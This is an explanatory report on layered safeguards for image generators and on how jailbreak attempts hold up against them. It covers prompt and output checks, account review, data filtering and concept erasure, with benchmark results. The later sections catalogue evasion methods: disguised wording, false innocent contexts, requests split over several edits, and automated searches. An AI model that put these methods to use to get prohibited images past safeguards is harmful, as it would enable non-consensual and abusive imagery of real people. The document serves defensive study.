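# Layered safeguards against jailbreaks of image generators, and how they hold when attackers adapt

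## What are image generators forbidden to make, and who tries to make them do it?

An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from text, other pictures, or both. The companies that run the large ones prohibit some kinds of pictures and enforce the ban with several checks between a user's request and the finished image. These checks and the model's safety training together form the safeguard stack, and each safeguard is a layer. A jailbreak is a request built to obtain an image that the provider's rules prohibit and its safeguards should stop.

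Small failure rates matter because the volume is so large. OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). If one in a million were a prohibited image that got past the safeguards, that would be 4,000 a week.

### How a generator makes a picture

Many image generators work by diffusion. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain the method through Stable Diffusion, a widely used example. In training, the system compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers and adds random noise in small steps until only noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy array, the step number and a numerical encoding of the accompanying text, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly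 predicts the noise and removes a little of it. A decoder then turns the resulting array into pixels.

The text steers this process at every step. The network makes two predictions, one with the user's text and one without, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

guided noise = noise without text + α × (noise with text − noise without text)

The factor α is greater than 1, so each step pulls the picture harder towards the description. Nothing in this loop compares the request with a rule. If the network learned from its training pictures what a prohibited scene looks like, a description of that scene will tend to produce it, unless the developer changes the model or adds a check around it.

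The other kind of generator sits inside a chat model. It represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, small coded units, and predicts them one after another, much as a chat model predicts words. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers safety testing of the image generator built into ChatGPT that year, describes the change from the company's earlier DALL·E models, which used diffusion. Outsiders have had to guess at the details. The best guess, according to the AI research newsletter Interconnects, is that GPT-4o first generates a rough image patch by patch and a diffusion model then finishes it, so the two methods can work together. This arrangement has a clear safety advantage because the chat model reads the request before any picture exists and can decline it.

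It also brought uploaded photographs into ordinary use. A generator that works from text alone can depict a recognisable person only if its training data included enough pictures of them, which in practice limits it to famous people, while one that edits photographs can depict anyone whose picture a user has. OpenAI listed this ability, along with photographic realism, among the new risks of the 2025 model, and warned that without safeguards the model could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. At launch the company barred all edits to realistic photographs of children. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) also promised tighter limits on nudity and graphic violence whenever a real person was in the picture.

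OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model's greater realism would, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes (faked images of real people or events). Version 2.6 can also keep reference images for reuse, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026), so users may now be able to make many pictures from one uploaded photograph.

A company's control over what people make with its image generator depends on where the model runs. OpenAI's generators are hosted models, which users can reach only through the company's servers, where it can check every request and every image. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, run them on their own machine and alter them. Zhang and colleagues reported that it had produced more than 12 billion images by 2024, a total that OpenAI's users now match in three weeks. Whoever runs an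 open-weight model also decides which checks to use with it. The download includes only the safeguards built into the weights, and a determined user can remove those with further training.

### Crimes and company rules

Providers word their rules differently but prohibit much the same content: sexual images of minors, sexual images of real people without their consent, graphic violence, material that promotes extremism or self-harm, and deceptive images of real people. Some of these images are illegal to make, while others only breach the user's contract with the provider.

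In Britain, sexual images of minors are a crime whether a camera or a model produced them. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a further offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator optimised for such material, which carries up to five years in prison. The offence does not cover developers of general-purpose models that offenders misuse. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that assesses reports of this material, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, and the percentage rise given in the factsheet implies about 13 the year before.

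Laws on sexual images of real adults are more recent. The government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a new offence of making, adapting or supplying "nudification tools", programs that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude one. It also lists a duty on online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if they were shared without consent.

The European Union amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. Cuatrecasas' legal summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider is in breach if its system is intended to produce such material. A provider is also in breach if the system's design makes such material reasonably foreseeable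 and reproducible, and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" against it. Weak safeguards can therefore put a provider in breach even if it never intended the system for this use.

The remaining categories are mostly prohibited by company rules, though some countries outlaw some extremist material, and a faked photograph can be used to commit fraud. Companies make these rules binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits promoting or facilitating self-harm, terrorism and hate-based violence. It also prohibits using a real person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic, circumventing the company's safeguards, and unsolicited safety testing. An attempted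 jailbreak therefore breaks the rules even if it produces no picture, and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find and fix its weaknesses, requires the company's permission.

Company rules tend to depend on context, which makes them hard to automate. OpenAI's 2025 rules generally allow violence in artistic or fictional pictures, but the company tries to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts. The rules allow a hateful symbol in a critical or educational picture but not in a recruitment poster. The rules also change. OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, then in 2025 allowed adult public figures and offered them a way to opt out.

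The checks also have to block a much larger share of prompts in some categories than in others. For the Images 2.5 system card, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to provoke violations and recorded what happened to each. In the hate category, the larger of the two models produced an acceptable picture for 88% of the prompts, so the checks had to block only 12%. In the sexual category, it produced an acceptable picture for 10% of the prompts and the checks blocked 89%. About half a percent of the sexual prompts got a prohibited image through.

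### Who tries, and what they will spend

People who try to obtain prohibited images differ mainly in how much they want them. They can be sorted into four rough types, although one person can move from one type to another. Few of them publish accounts, so how much effort each type will make is inferred from motive.

The curious user wants to find out what the generator will refuse to make. This person types something provocative, gets a refusal, perhaps rewords it once or twice, and then loses interest, having spent a few minutes and no money. Almost any working check will stop them, and the main danger is a generator that complies at the first request.

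A casual abuser often has a particular victim in mind, such as a classmate, a former partner or a celebrity, and needs only one convincing picture. Such a person might spend an evening and the price of a subscription on it, but will use whichever tool is easiest to misuse. That is why dedicated nudification apps matter so much to this group, and why a mainstream generator with weak checks can attract very large numbers of abusers, as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did around the start of 2026.

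The adaptive attacker is a persistent individual who learns from refusals, changing requests in response to how the safeguards behave and continuing for days or weeks, sometimes with several accounts. This mainly takes time, and faster generators allow more attempts per hour. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's quickest model can produce a low-quality image in as little as six seconds, which would allow about 2,400 attempts in four hours if nothing intervened. But that many attempts leave a record, and a provider that reviews a user's requests over time can suspend the account well before the four hours are up.

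Organised groups sell images, or access to a system that will make them. They can spend heavily on computing, accounts and skilled labour because a method that works once brings in revenue from every customer. The British factsheet reports that offenders adapt off-the-shelf models to produce child sexual abuse material and sell them to others for "significant profits". A group that adapts its own copy of a model never encounters a hosted provider's checks, so restraining it falls to the law. Providers can act against the resale of hosted access, and OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models.

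A safeguard stack on a hosted model is therefore most useful against the first three types. It can also make the model harder for sellers to use and push some of them towards open-weight ones.

### Defence in depth and its measures

These stacks rely on defence in depth, which places several safeguards in sequence so that a harmful request has to get past every one. The term comes from military planning, where an army arranges successive lines of defence because it expects the enemy to break through the first. Engineers in hazardous industries adopted the idea. In a typical nuclear power station, metal cladding encloses the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and a containment building surrounds both, so that a leak in one barrier need not reach the public. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's best-known image, the "Swiss cheese model", to the psychologist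 James Reason's 1990 work. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The model comes from the study of accidents, where the holes line up by chance, whereas a jailbreaker deliberately searches for a place where they line up.

Three measures describe how well a stack of safeguards performs. Recall is the share of prohibited images or requests that a check catches. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image. Over-refusal is blocking requests that the rules allow.

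OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives numbers for the first two. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to provoke violations, let the generator produce the pictures, and counted how many each check would have stopped. An automated judge labeled 685 of the pictures as violations. The check on finished images caught 598 of them, a recall of 87.3%. Adding the check on prompt text raised the total to 658, a recall of 96.1%. The remaining 27 would have reached the user. They make up 3.9% of the prohibited pictures but 0.9% of the prompts, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated.

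The unit matters even more when users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again. But the success rate per attempt still understates what a persistent user can get, although it describes curious users fairly well.

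Adding safeguards can also increase over-refusal, the blocking of acceptable requests. In a 2025 test on prompts from human red-teamers, OpenAI measured GPT-4o's image generation first with only the prompt and output checks switched on, and then with the chat model's own refusals added. The added refusals cut the rate of prohibited output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts chosen to resemble everyday use, they made little difference, with prohibited output falling from 7.1% to 6.8% and over-refusal rising from 0.4% to 0.7%.

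Providers sometimes knowingly accept false positives. OpenAI set its classifier for uploaded photographs to treat doubtful cases as children. In the company's test set, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but about one in five of the pictures it put in that class were wrongly classified.

A safeguard can catch every harmful request by blocking everything, so safeguards can be compared fairly only when they refuse the same share of harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues, who test safeguards for text models, adjust every system to refuse 15% of harmless requests before comparing them. They call that rate impractically high for most applications, so their test favors the defender.

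## What does each check do, and what does it miss?

Each check in a safeguard stack uses different evidence, and much of what it misses depends on evidence it doesn't receive. A prompt check examines the user's words without a picture. An output check has the finished picture but often lacks facts about it, such as whether the person shown agreed to appear. Account-level enforcement can use a user's whole history, but it acts after some of the pictures have been made.

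### One request through OpenAI's stack

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague to ChatGPT and asks for an edit meant to humiliate them. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for Images 2.5 describes three points at which this request can be stopped before a picture reaches the user.

A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy and refuses it if the two conflict. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal because it happens before the image generator receives anything. If the request passes, it goes to the image system with the photograph. There, a "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about its policies and the intent behind a request, examines the photograph and the text. If it finds that either breaks the rules, the generator never starts. Otherwise the generator makes the edited picture, and the safety reasoning model checks it before the user receives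 it.

OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards, though it gives details only for biological misuse. Such misuse is a concern for image generators because recent ones can draw accurate diagrams with readable text. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0, it asked a bioweapons expert to assess whether the model's pictures might help a novice make dangerous substances, and the expert judged a few accurate enough that they might. The safety reasoning model now applies a biological policy to every input and output. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

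Between April and September 2026, OpenAI moved the upstream decision from classifiers, which made it in Images 2.0, to a language model in Images 2.5. It also added a combined analysis of picture and prompt to catch malicious edits. On the prompts OpenAI used to compare the two versions, the share that got a prohibited picture through fell from 1.64% to 1.09% with the larger 2.5 model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Images 2.6 followed in November with its own system card, which is listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

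OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for video, but with more material to check. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the checks cover video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of scenes, and a dedicated classifier for child sexual abuse material works alongside the reasoning model at the output. ETV Bharat reported that Images 2.6 can make animated GIFs, so its output check also has to handle sequences of frames.

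### Checks on the text of a request

A keyword list, the simplest prompt check, blocks any request that contains a listed word and takes about a millisecond. Because it matches letters without interpreting their meaning, it misses prohibited requests phrased in ordinary words. It also blocks harmless requests that contain a listed word, such as some medical or art-historical ones.

A check on meaning can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe a check that compares a prompt's embedding with those of a set of known unsafe phrases. It blocks the prompt if

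the highest value of cos(prompt, unsafe phrase) > τ

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is close to 1 when the meanings are close, and τ is a threshold that the developer sets. The researchers add a version for requests whose parts are harmless separately but offensive together. It uses one set of sensitive places and another of inappropriate acts, and flags a prompt only if it is close to something in both. These checks can recognise a paraphrase, but someone has to think of the reference phrases first.

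A learned classifier is instead trained to recognise harmful content from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that accepts text and images and returns a score for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Outside developers can use it for free, and Google and Microsoft offer similar services. A learned classifier tends to do poorly on kinds of content that were rare or absent in its training examples. If the provider changes its rules, the classifier may need new examples and more training.

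A language-model policy check avoids that retraining. The provider writes its rules in ordinary language and asks the model whether a request breaks them, so adding a rule only takes a new paragraph. The model can also consider context, which many company rules require. But its judgement depends on how carefully the provider words the policy, and it can be far too strict.

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues) compared all of these except the embedding check, using 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 prohibited prompts and 2,000 jailbreaks. The recall figures in the table cover the prohibited prompts and jailbreaks together.

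| Prompt check | Recall | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General keyword list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Small learned classifier with the highest recall | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| Microsoft Azure text moderation | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| Google text moderation | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with worked examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |

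The larger language model caught the largest share of harmful prompts but also blocked more than half of the harmless ones, which would make it unusable in a product. Adding worked examples to its instructions lowered that rate to 28.7%, which is still very high. The best small classifier performed about as well overall as GPT-4o-mini and took 18 milliseconds per prompt. These language models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

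OpenAI's moderation model has low recall partly because its threshold is high. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, it scores the harmful one higher 93% of the time. Its scores therefore separate the two groups well, and lowering the threshold would catch more harmful prompts but also raise more false alarms. Recall also depends on the subject of the prompt. The model caught 70% of the sexual prompts but only 5% of those that infringed copyright.

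All 2,000 jailbreaks came from one published attack, and most of the checks caught them more often than they caught plain prohibited requests. The recall figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the checks would work against an attacker who adapts.

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from a keyword list. Their benchmark has 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including violence, drug crime, trademarked logos and political figures. They generate two pictures from each prompt, and a model is given a description of what the prompt was meant to produce and checks both pictures for it. The risk ratio is the share of prompts for which the model flags at least one picture. With no filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a risk ratio of 79.0%. A small text classifier reduced it to 17.0% and a keyword list to 11.9%.

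The list did well because the researchers wrote it for the categories in their own benchmark, after finding that existing lists did not cover them. They had also used a language model to polish the prompts until their meaning was clear, which made them more likely to contain words a list could catch. The comparison used only risky prompts, so blocking harmless requests could not lower a filter's score. The general list in the other benchmark, which had 15.6% recall, is probably a better guide to how an off-the-shelf list would perform.

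Even a perfect prompt filter would miss some prohibited images, because the generator adds many details the prompt doesn't mention. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) points out that apparently innocent descriptions of a person can produce nudity. Generators also handle negation badly. Zhao and colleagues explain that a sentence saying something is forbidden may lead the generator to draw it. To catch these cases, a provider has to check the image itself.

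### Checks on uploaded pictures

Providers use hash matching to find known illegal images. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from an uploaded picture and checks it against a list of hashes from images that investigators have already identified. The method works only for pictures on the list, so providers add classifiers that try to recognise new material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends both tools to outside developers. OpenAI itself matches uploads against a library from Thorn, an American child-protection charity, and runs Thorn's classifier on them, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*.

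Few organisations can build such a classifier because the material needed to train it is illegal to possess. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market, and notes that suppliers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses of how well their classifiers work. Platforms that disclose which one they use mostly name Thorn's or Google's, so many companies may share the same blind spots. OpenAI now also lists a model card for its own abuse-image classifier.

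Many prohibited edits start from a lawful photograph, such as a holiday snapshot. The photograph and the requested change may each be allowed on their own, so the combined analysis in Images 2.5 checks them together. Now that version 2.6 can save reference images, checking them only at upload is not enough, and the provider has to check them again with each new request.

No classifier can tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to the edit. It may recognise a famous face and estimate an age, with errors like those described earlier for OpenAI's classifier of children. For Sora 2, OpenAI relied on recorded permission instead. At launch, it blocked videos of real people except users who had given permission through a special feature, and it restricted uploads of photographs that showed a realistic person. These restrictions also stopped many harmless uses, such as animating a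 family photograph.

### Checks on the finished picture

Many older output checks build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching description similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. In some of these checks, a small classifier learns which embeddings belong to prohibited pictures. *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes a different kind of check from CompVis, a German research group that helped create Stable Diffusion. It measures how close a picture's embedding is to those of a fixed set of prohibited concepts. Both kinds are fast, but they can miss small details and the relations between objects because a single embedding summarises the whole picture.

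A multimodal reasoning model receives a picture with a written policy and can interpret what is happening in the picture. Jin and colleagues tested CLIP-based and multimodal checks on 5,439 prohibited and 6,000 harmless pictures from ten generators. The two best CLIP-based detectors caught about 54% of the prohibited pictures. GPT-4o caught 86.4% and wrongly flagged only 2.9% of the harmless ones. But LlavaGuard, a smaller multimodal model built for this task, caught only 44.9% and took more than 12 seconds per picture, compared with about a fifth of a second for the CLIP-based detectors. Microsoft's general moderation service caught 21.4%, and OpenAI's caught 4.0%.

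The older detectors also tend to specialise. Zhang and colleagues put two of them behind Stable Diffusion 1.4. One was designed to find sexual images, and the other, Q16, to find offensive images more generally. In the table, a lower risk ratio means better protection.

| Type of picture | No filter | Sexual-image detector | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 17.2% | 83.4% |
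| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 81.6% | 36.5% |
| Bloody scenes | 67.6% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |

A developer who installed only the sexual-image detector would have almost no protection against gore. Adding Q16 would help with gore, but neither detector does much about logos. The risk ratio is stricter than recall because when both pictures from a prompt are prohibited, the filter must catch both to succeed. A filter that caught 80% of such pictures independently would succeed on only 64% of those prompts.

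Even a very good output check lacks information that isn't in the image. The same realistic picture of a politician accepting an envelope could illustrate a satirical article or support a false accusation. The prompt may help distinguish these uses, which is one reason to include it in the check's input. Missing context may also explain why criminal wrongdoing was the weakest category for the larger Images 2.5 model, with 2.9% of the test prompts getting a prohibited picture through, since whether a diagram helps someone commit a crime depends partly on its accuracy and on who has it.

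Jin and colleagues also tested a whole pipeline, with GPT-4o-mini checking prompts and a CLIP-based detector checking pictures. They rewrote 400 prohibited prompts with each of five attack methods and measured two rates. The bypass rate is the share of rewritten prompts that get past both checks, while the attack success rate counts only those that also produce a harmful picture. For the two most evasive methods, about half of the prompts or slightly more got past both checks, but human reviewers confirmed a harmful picture for at most 8% of them. Most of the prompts that got through had lost their harmful content in the rewriting, so a bypass rate can make a pipeline look much weaker than it is.

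### Reviewing a user's record

Account-level enforcement uses patterns across a user's requests, which checks on single requests can't detect. Ten edits of the same woman's photograph may each pass as harmless but together suggest harassment. Dozens of refusals followed by one success suggest that someone is searching for a gap. For Sora 2, OpenAI uses automated detection and human review to find such patterns, then removes content or penalises the user. It tells users about the action and lets them respond. Its child safety team reports any child sexual abuse material it finds.

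Account review usually happens too late to stop the first prohibited picture, and a casual abuser may need only one. A new account has no history, so someone who opens several can spread their attempts among them. Account-level enforcement is therefore most useful against people who need many attempts or pictures, provided the company can connect their accounts.

### Changing the generator itself

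Unlike the checks described so far, model-side safeguards try to reduce what the generator can or will draw, starting with its training data. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in that data, including sexual content involving minors. A generator trained without illegal images can still produce them by combining ideas it learned from separate pictures. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend that developers also remove pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have promised to follow such recommendations.

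Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether this filtering works. They first tried more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children in two datasets. The best found 93.9% of these pictures but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Applied to the billions of pictures that commercial developers use, it would miss millions that show children.

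The researchers then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the datasets. For legal and ethical reasons they used a harmless stand-in for the prohibited content, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether each picture showed one. Their measure of difficulty was the number of prompts that a user would need. If a single prompt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

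1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and the measure is the smallest n that brings this chance up to a chosen high level. To protect a hosted model, a filter would have to make n very large. In the experiment, 12 prompts at most were enough after filtering, only a few more than without it. Filtering did have some effect, since the children in the pictures looked at least six years older. But retraining the filtered model removed most of the protection, and it could restore the missing concept even if the filter had caught every child.

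Filtering also damaged legitimate uses. The filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to show a young woman when asked for a woman or a mother. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight ones. Their largest dataset had 34 million pictures, far fewer than a commercial one, but they expect the filter to be weaker on a bigger dataset because more images of children would get past it. A more serious limitation is the use of children wearing glasses as a stand-in, because that combination may be easier or harder for a generator to produce than the one the filter is meant to prevent.

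A much broader filter can work, but it can also produce a generator that few customers would want. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from the training data, after which they could not get it to draw a person.

Concept erasure starts from a finished model and trains it to stop drawing something. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* presents it as a way to avoid the cost of training again from the beginning. An early method, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, reverses the guidance step that normally pulls a picture towards its description. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model and uses it to calculate a target:

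target noise = noise without text − η × (noise with concept − noise without text)

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. The minus sign makes the target point away from the concept. The developer then trains the model to minimise

(new model's noise with concept − target noise)²

After this training, a prompt that names the concept steers the picture away from it. But the training ties the erasure to particular words. The model may still contain much of what it learned about how the concept looks, and a prompt that describes the concept in other words may still produce it.

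Safety fine-tuning trains an image generator on examples of good and bad results. *SafetyDPO*, a method described in *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), uses a synthetic dataset of paired harmful and safe pictures with matching text. It uses direct preference optimisation to make the safe picture in each pair more likely relative to the harmful one. The developers train several small sets of extra weights, called experts, and merge them into a single model. The model may still produce kinds of harmful pictures that are missing from the dataset.

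Zhang and colleagues compared nine model-side defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three methods fine-tuned the model, and three edited some of its weights directly, without training. The other three left the weights unchanged and steered each picture away from unwanted concepts during generation. Fine-tuning worked best against several kinds of sexual, violent and disturbing content at once. Every method did poorly on copyright, probably because the characters and logos involved have so little in common. SPEED, one of the editing methods, cut the risk ratio for political figures from 91.4% to 20.1%, but for cartoon characters the ratio was slightly higher with SPEED (85.4%) than without it (82.6%).

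Stronger protection generally meant worse pictures. MACE, a fine-tuning method, was among the most effective in nearly every category. But in the test on sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content, it lowered a score for how well pictures matched their descriptions from 31.0 to 25.1. The other two fine-tuning methods kept that score at 30 or above.

A developer can also train a model to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture. OpenAI does this in the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, where the system reasons about a request before drawing. On prompts designed to provoke violations, 22.0% of the pictures from the ordinary mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. But after the prompt and output checks, the share of pictures that were either acceptable or blocked was nearly the same, at 99.1% in the ordinary mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. The checks would probably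 have caught most of the violations that thinking mode avoided. Users still benefit, since they get a usable picture where they might have got a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues get a similar effect without changing the generator. When their prompt check finds a problem, a separate language model rewrites the request, keeping its harmless purpose, and an output check examines the resulting picture. If the picture fails, the system tries again in a safer visual style. On a set of prompts that tend to produce sexual images, the share of clean pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 67.9% to between 86.7% and 92.7%, depending on the language model. Rewriting can leave in something harmful or give an honest user a picture they did not ask for.

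### What remains when users hold the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the prompt and output checks without changing the generator, because they are separate components that the program calls before and after generation. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, for example, is a separate model. Defences that steer each picture during generation are just as easy to switch off, because they are in the program, not the weights. Account-level enforcement is impossible because the provider never receives the requests.

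The remaining safeguards are data filtering, concept erasure and safety fine-tuning, which developers of open-weight models do not seem to have used widely. Zhang and colleagues ran their benchmark on eight such models without any outer checks and found average risk ratios between 77% and 92%. More capable models tended to have higher ratios, probably because they follow complicated instructions better. PixArt, one of the eight, had a ratio of only 20.8% for explicit pornography but 92.8% for weapons and conflict. The researchers infer that its developers built in a safeguard against pornography and little else.

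These safeguards last only until someone retrains the model. Creţu and colleagues propose that, for an open-weight model, restoring the prohibited ability should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Child filtering fell far short of this demanding standard. Hosted models can face the same problem if the provider lets customers fine-tune them, but the provider can inspect the training pictures and keep its outer checks in place. A developer who has released the weights can do neither, and cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

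## How do users try to evade the checks?

Users can avoid a provider's safeguards by running an open-weight model without its checks. Most other methods are ways to get a request past the checks on a hosted model. In a 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues sort these by how much the attacker knows about the model, and by whether the attacker changes characters, words or whole sentences. The table instead groups methods by what the user does, because it is more useful for a policy team to see which layer each method strains and which other layer might still stop it. The last column gives rough judgements, not measurements.

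| What the user does | Why it can work | Layer it strains | Layer placed to catch it | Skill or money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises the wording | The text no longer resembles what the check recognises, but the generator still draws the prohibited scene | Prompt check | Output check | Skill with language; almost no money |
| Gives the request an innocent-seeming context | Many rules depend on purpose, and the check cannot verify a stated purpose | Prompt check, especially a language model applying a policy | Output check | Little of either |
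| Spreads the request over several edits | Each step looks harmless separately | Any check that judges one request at a time | Output check on every new picture; account-level enforcement | Patience; perhaps a subscription |
| Puts the request into an uploaded image | Part of the meaning is outside the text | Input-image check | Combined analysis of picture and text; output check | Little of either |
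| Repeats a request | Each attempt gives a different picture, and the output check misses some | Output check | Account-level enforcement | No skill; time and the price of many pictures |
| Automates the search | Software uses each response to choose the next attempt | Prompt and output checks | Account-level enforcement | Programming skill or someone else's software; fees for many requests |
| Goes round the provider | Stolen or resold access hides who is asking; an unguarded model has no outer checks | Account-level enforcement | Prompt and output checks on hosted access; only model-side safeguards on an unguarded model | The price of access, or a powerful computer and some technical skill |

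### Why words are a poor guide to the picture

Several of these methods work because a prompt check has to predict from the words alone whether the generator will draw something harmful. The check and the generator are usually separate programs, and they can interpret the same words differently.

In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into the numbers that guide image generation. A keyword list compares letters, and a learned classifier depends on its own training examples, so neither necessarily processes a prompt the way the encoder does. Text that means nothing to a person can change the encoder's output. The 2024 survey describes an experiment in which adding five random characters to a prompt significantly altered the picture.

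T2I-RiskyPrompt, a later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tested five published attack methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one filter at a time. A method that replaced telltale words with invented ones often got past the keyword list, but it did worse than the other four against a classifier that judges meaning. The invented words still carried the prohibited meaning when converted to numbers, and the classifier could detect it. Methods that used a language model to describe the subject indirectly got past that classifier more often.

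But a disguised prompt must get past the check and still lead the generator to draw the prohibited subject. Jin and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if a harmful picture gets past both checks and matches what the user originally wanted. These conditions conflict because the further the wording moves from the prohibited subject, the less likely the generator is to draw it.

In their pipeline test, described earlier, the two most evasive methods produced pictures that matched the original request only 30% to 48% of the time. Another method produced such odd text that fewer than 1% of its prompts got through, probably because the language model checking them could easily recognise random strings.

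Some generators also draw a milder picture than the prompt describes. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the larger model produced an acceptable picture for 77% of the prompts written to provoke violations. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares two other generators on a shared set of risky prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to alter a risky request and draw something safer, and 52% of its results were safe. For Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, 40% of results were safe. It usually either blocked a request or, when its filters failed, produced a highly toxic picture. A missed prompt does more damage with a generator like Seedream, because only the output check can then stop the picture.

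### Disguised wording and innocent contexts

The survey found that defences worked better against prompts that named the prohibited subject than against ones that avoided naming it. *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper about a defence for image generators, notes that rewording prompts by hand takes careful crafting, while methods that work on the numerical form of the text are easier to automate.

Users can exploit exceptions in a company's rules by giving a request an innocent-seeming context. If a provider allows a hateful symbol in an educational picture, for example, its checks have to consider the picture's purpose, and a user can lie about that. A stricter rule would prevent this, but it would also block teachers and journalists.

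The output check is a useful second layer when users lie about their purpose, because a false explanation doesn't change what the finished picture shows. It works best for content that the provider prohibits regardless of purpose. For satire or news, the check may need the prompt to interpret the picture correctly, so a false explanation in the prompt can still get a prohibited picture through.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of roughly this type. The researchers placed each rule-breaking element in an otherwise ordinary scene, because naive filters often refuse requests that are too explicit. When they asked for these scenes in a single text request, GPT-5 produced a harmful picture 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 did so 44.0% of the time. Three AI models judged the pictures, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of human reviewers on a sample. The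 researchers did not test the same elements without the ordinary scene, so the effect of adding it is unknown.

### Spreading a request over several edits

The same study can isolate the effect of splitting a request, because the researchers wrote four versions of the request for each target scene. The versions used a single text prompt, an edit to one picture, a combination of several pictures, or a conversation in which the system makes a picture and then edits it three times. The researchers designed the parts to look harmless on their own.

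Using a conversation raised the rate of harmful pictures from 26.4% to 31.3% for GPT-5, and from 44.0% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5. Combining pictures gave GPT-5 its highest rate, 34.8%, but made almost no difference for Gemini. An output check receives much the same prohibited picture whichever method the user chooses. If it caught that picture reliably, the method would hardly matter, so these differences suggest that both systems' protection depended partly on how the request was worded.

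Several open-weight models showed the opposite pattern. OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8% for a single text request to 17.4% for a conversation. This is probably because weaker models lose track of the scene during repeated edits and never produce the intended picture. If so, this method becomes more useful to attackers as editing improves. OpenAI promotes Images 2.6 partly on how well it preserves a character's features through repeated edits, according to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the release.

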